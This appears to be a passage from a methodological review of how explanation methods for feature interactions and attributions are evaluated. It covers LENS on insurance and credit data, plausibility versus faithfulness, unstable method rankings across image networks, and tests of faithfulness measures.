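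Gao and Sun's synthetic tests did not predict how choosing pairs by strength would compare with LENS on real data. On all of their synthetic designs, taking the strongest pairs from one model gave the same average results as LENS, provided that LENS set the length of the list. On the insurance data, the strongest pairs did worse than LENS in all 15 comparisons (five splits at each of three sample sizes). The difference did not appear on the synthetic designs because their true pairs were also the strongest.

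This does not show that LENS is more faithful. In the first split, a list of the strongest pairs includes the interaction between vehicle age and region, which reproduces poorly. Including it is correct if the purpose is to describe the first model. The pair has little predictive gain because the pattern does not hold for other customers, so this measure penalises a method for reporting a mistake that the model really makes.

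The results with 20,000 policies show this even more clearly. The trees predicted worse than the additive model, but adding an average of 6.6 pairs from the trees to the additive model made it predict better than either original model. LENS had selected the useful interactions and omitted the harmful ones. That list would suit an insurer, but an auditor trying to explain why the trees predicted so badly would need the omitted interactions.

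Gao and Sun found a similar pattern in two credit datasets, each with 23 features and 253 pairs. The trees were no better than an additive model on either dataset. LENS reported about two pairs on the first and about five on the second. Adding those pairs left the prediction error unchanged on the first dataset and lowered it slightly on the second, while adding all 253 made the predictions worse on both. The trees still contained these interactions and used them to score every applicant.

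The short lists also varied with the sample. On average, two lists from different splits shared only 5 per cent of their combined pairs on the first dataset and 21 per cent on the second. Gao and Sun consider a short, changing list the appropriate result when interactions are weak. That is reasonable for interactions in the population, but each model still has its own definite set of interactions.

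Correlated features cause a different problem. A pair that contains a close copy of a feature improves the predictions nearly as much as the pair with the original feature, even if the model ignores the copy. A small difference in error may therefore be the only sign that the explanation names a feature the model does not use.

The insurance data provides better evidence that some of the interactions are real. Eleven pairs appeared on LENS's list in at least four of the five splits. They include all eight pairs that one or both of two earlier actuarial studies had reported, although those studies agreed on only two. The chance that 11 pairs drawn at random from the 36 would include all eight is about one in 180,000.

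Gao and Sun also checked the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, in the raw data. New cars of a brand coded B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year. Older cars of that brand had 0.08, and new cars of other brands had between 0.10 and 0.19. These claim rates would be the same even if the trees had ignored the interaction, so testing whether the trees use it requires examining their predictions.

### Agreement with people

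*How does this interaction affect me?*, which introduced Archipelago, also compares explanations of real text and image classifiers with human annotations. This comparison measures plausibility, meaning whether an explanation matches what people consider important. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* that a network may rely on spurious cues that don't match human perception. An explanation that correctly reported those cues would disagree with the annotations.

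An explanation of how a network classifies "not bad" can be plausible without being faithful. People read the phrase as mild praise. Suppose a network adds up a score for each word and classifies the phrase as negative. A method that reports a strong positive interaction between the two words matches how people read the phrase but is wrong about the network, which has no interaction between them.

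Fumagalli and colleagues found a strongly positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT for one film review. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from measuring the model's output with different words masked.

Annotations are more useful when someone has already checked how the network behaves. If the network gives "not bad" a positive score, "bad" a negative score, and both "not" and an empty text scores near zero, the second difference is positive. A method that reports no interaction between the words has then missed one, at least if interactions are defined by second differences. This follows from the four outputs alone, so annotators can mainly help by suggesting which phrases to try.

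### Rankings that change between real networks

A planted benchmark can predict how methods rank on real networks only if those networks largely agree on a ranking. Duan and colleagues tested for such agreement using eight methods that score the pixels of an image. They used six kinds of image network and four datasets, including datasets of food, places and remote-sensing images.

To rank the methods, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. If an explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly. In a second procedure, they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case a faithful explanation should make accuracy fall slowly. They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's correlation was above 0.8. With eight methods, moving one from first to fifth place is enough to bring the correlation below 0.8.

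| Comparison of two rankings | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|
| Different networks, same dataset and procedure | 2 of 18 |
| Different datasets, same kind of network and procedure | 5 of 18 |
| Different procedures, same network and dataset | 0 of 9 |

For a single network, by contrast, the rankings halfway through training and at the end were almost identical. The differences between networks are therefore unlikely to be random measurement error.

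They may still come partly from the way Duan and colleagues measured faithfulness. Their two procedures for measuring it never agreed strongly, even on the same network. Removing pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, and networks may react differently to the gaps. The researchers also tried an existing technique that fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels, but found no strong correlations among the four combinations they tested. Some of the variation in the first two rows of the table may therefore reflect how networks respond to damaged images rather than how faithful the explanations are.

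Disagreement between real networks also limits how well any planted benchmark can do. Treat each ranking as a vector of length 1, centred on zero, so that the correlation between two rankings is their inner product. If k real networks have rankings with an average correlation of r, the average of their vectors has length

√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

This is the highest average correlation that any fixed ranking can have with the k networks. As k grows, it approaches √r. If r is 0.5, the best possible benchmark would then average about 0.71, and 0.6 would be a good result. A direct test should therefore report r together with the correlation between the planted and the real rankings.

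Duan and colleagues studied scores for single pixels, so r could be higher or lower for interaction methods. But the results on planted functions give little reason to expect very stable rankings. For example, DIAMOND kept its false discoveries below the target on F1–F10 but reported false pairs in most runs on additive functions.

### The case for planted tests as a necessary check

Planted tests would still be useful if the two rankings were only weakly correlated. Most interaction methods are presented as working on any model, or on any model of a certain kind. One clear failure refutes such a general claim, as with the hand-built networks of Zhang and colleagues, although no success can prove it.

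How much a failure on planted interactions matters for a real network depends on its cause. The H-statistic failed on Oh's networks because it divides by the pair's total variation. It does the same on any real network, such as one trained on medical records, so it should have similar trouble wherever there are strong main effects and many nearly irrelevant features.

Analysis of variance failed on F3 because it tests for plain products, which may matter less elsewhere. A researcher with grounds to believe that a real network mostly multiplies its inputs could still use it. A method that finds no interaction between features 6 and 7 of F5 would be correct if the inputs are between 0 and 1, since the two features do not interact on that range. So before rejecting a method for a low score, a researcher should find out which terms it missed and why.

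Without planted tests, the measures used on real networks would also go unchecked. Selbæk and Hammer ran this kind of check on the measures by deliberately damaging explanations of models trained on the 13 real datasets, so they knew the intact explanation was better. In one version they added noise as large as each curve's variation. In another they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure preferred the intact explanation. Guessing would score 0.5.

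| Measure | Noise added | Values shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's measure | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with average values and checks whether the output changes as the scores predict. Infidelity makes a similar comparison for random changes to the input, but the shuffled explanation scored better on it in about two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity depends mainly on the sizes of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure whether a few features get most of the credit. Noise often increases that concentration, so ranking methods on a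 real network by sparseness would tend to favour the noisier explanations.

The good results also need some caution, because Selbæk and Hammer damaged curves and their own measure works on curves, so the test may favor it. They note that damaging the scores for separate rows instead might change how the measures rank.

The same approach would work for interactions. A tester could calculate the second differences of a small real network, replace some of the strongest pairs in the resulting list with weak ones, and check whether a proposed faithfulness measure gives the altered list a lower score. A measure that passed could then help rank methods in a direct test.

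A tester can also make planted functions more like the network being explained by keeping the real inputs and the same architecture, replacing only the target with a formula, and training a new network on it. This preserves the number of features and the correlations between them, both of which affected the results above. It cannot preserve the form of the original network's interactions, because the tester has to write the formula before knowing what they are.
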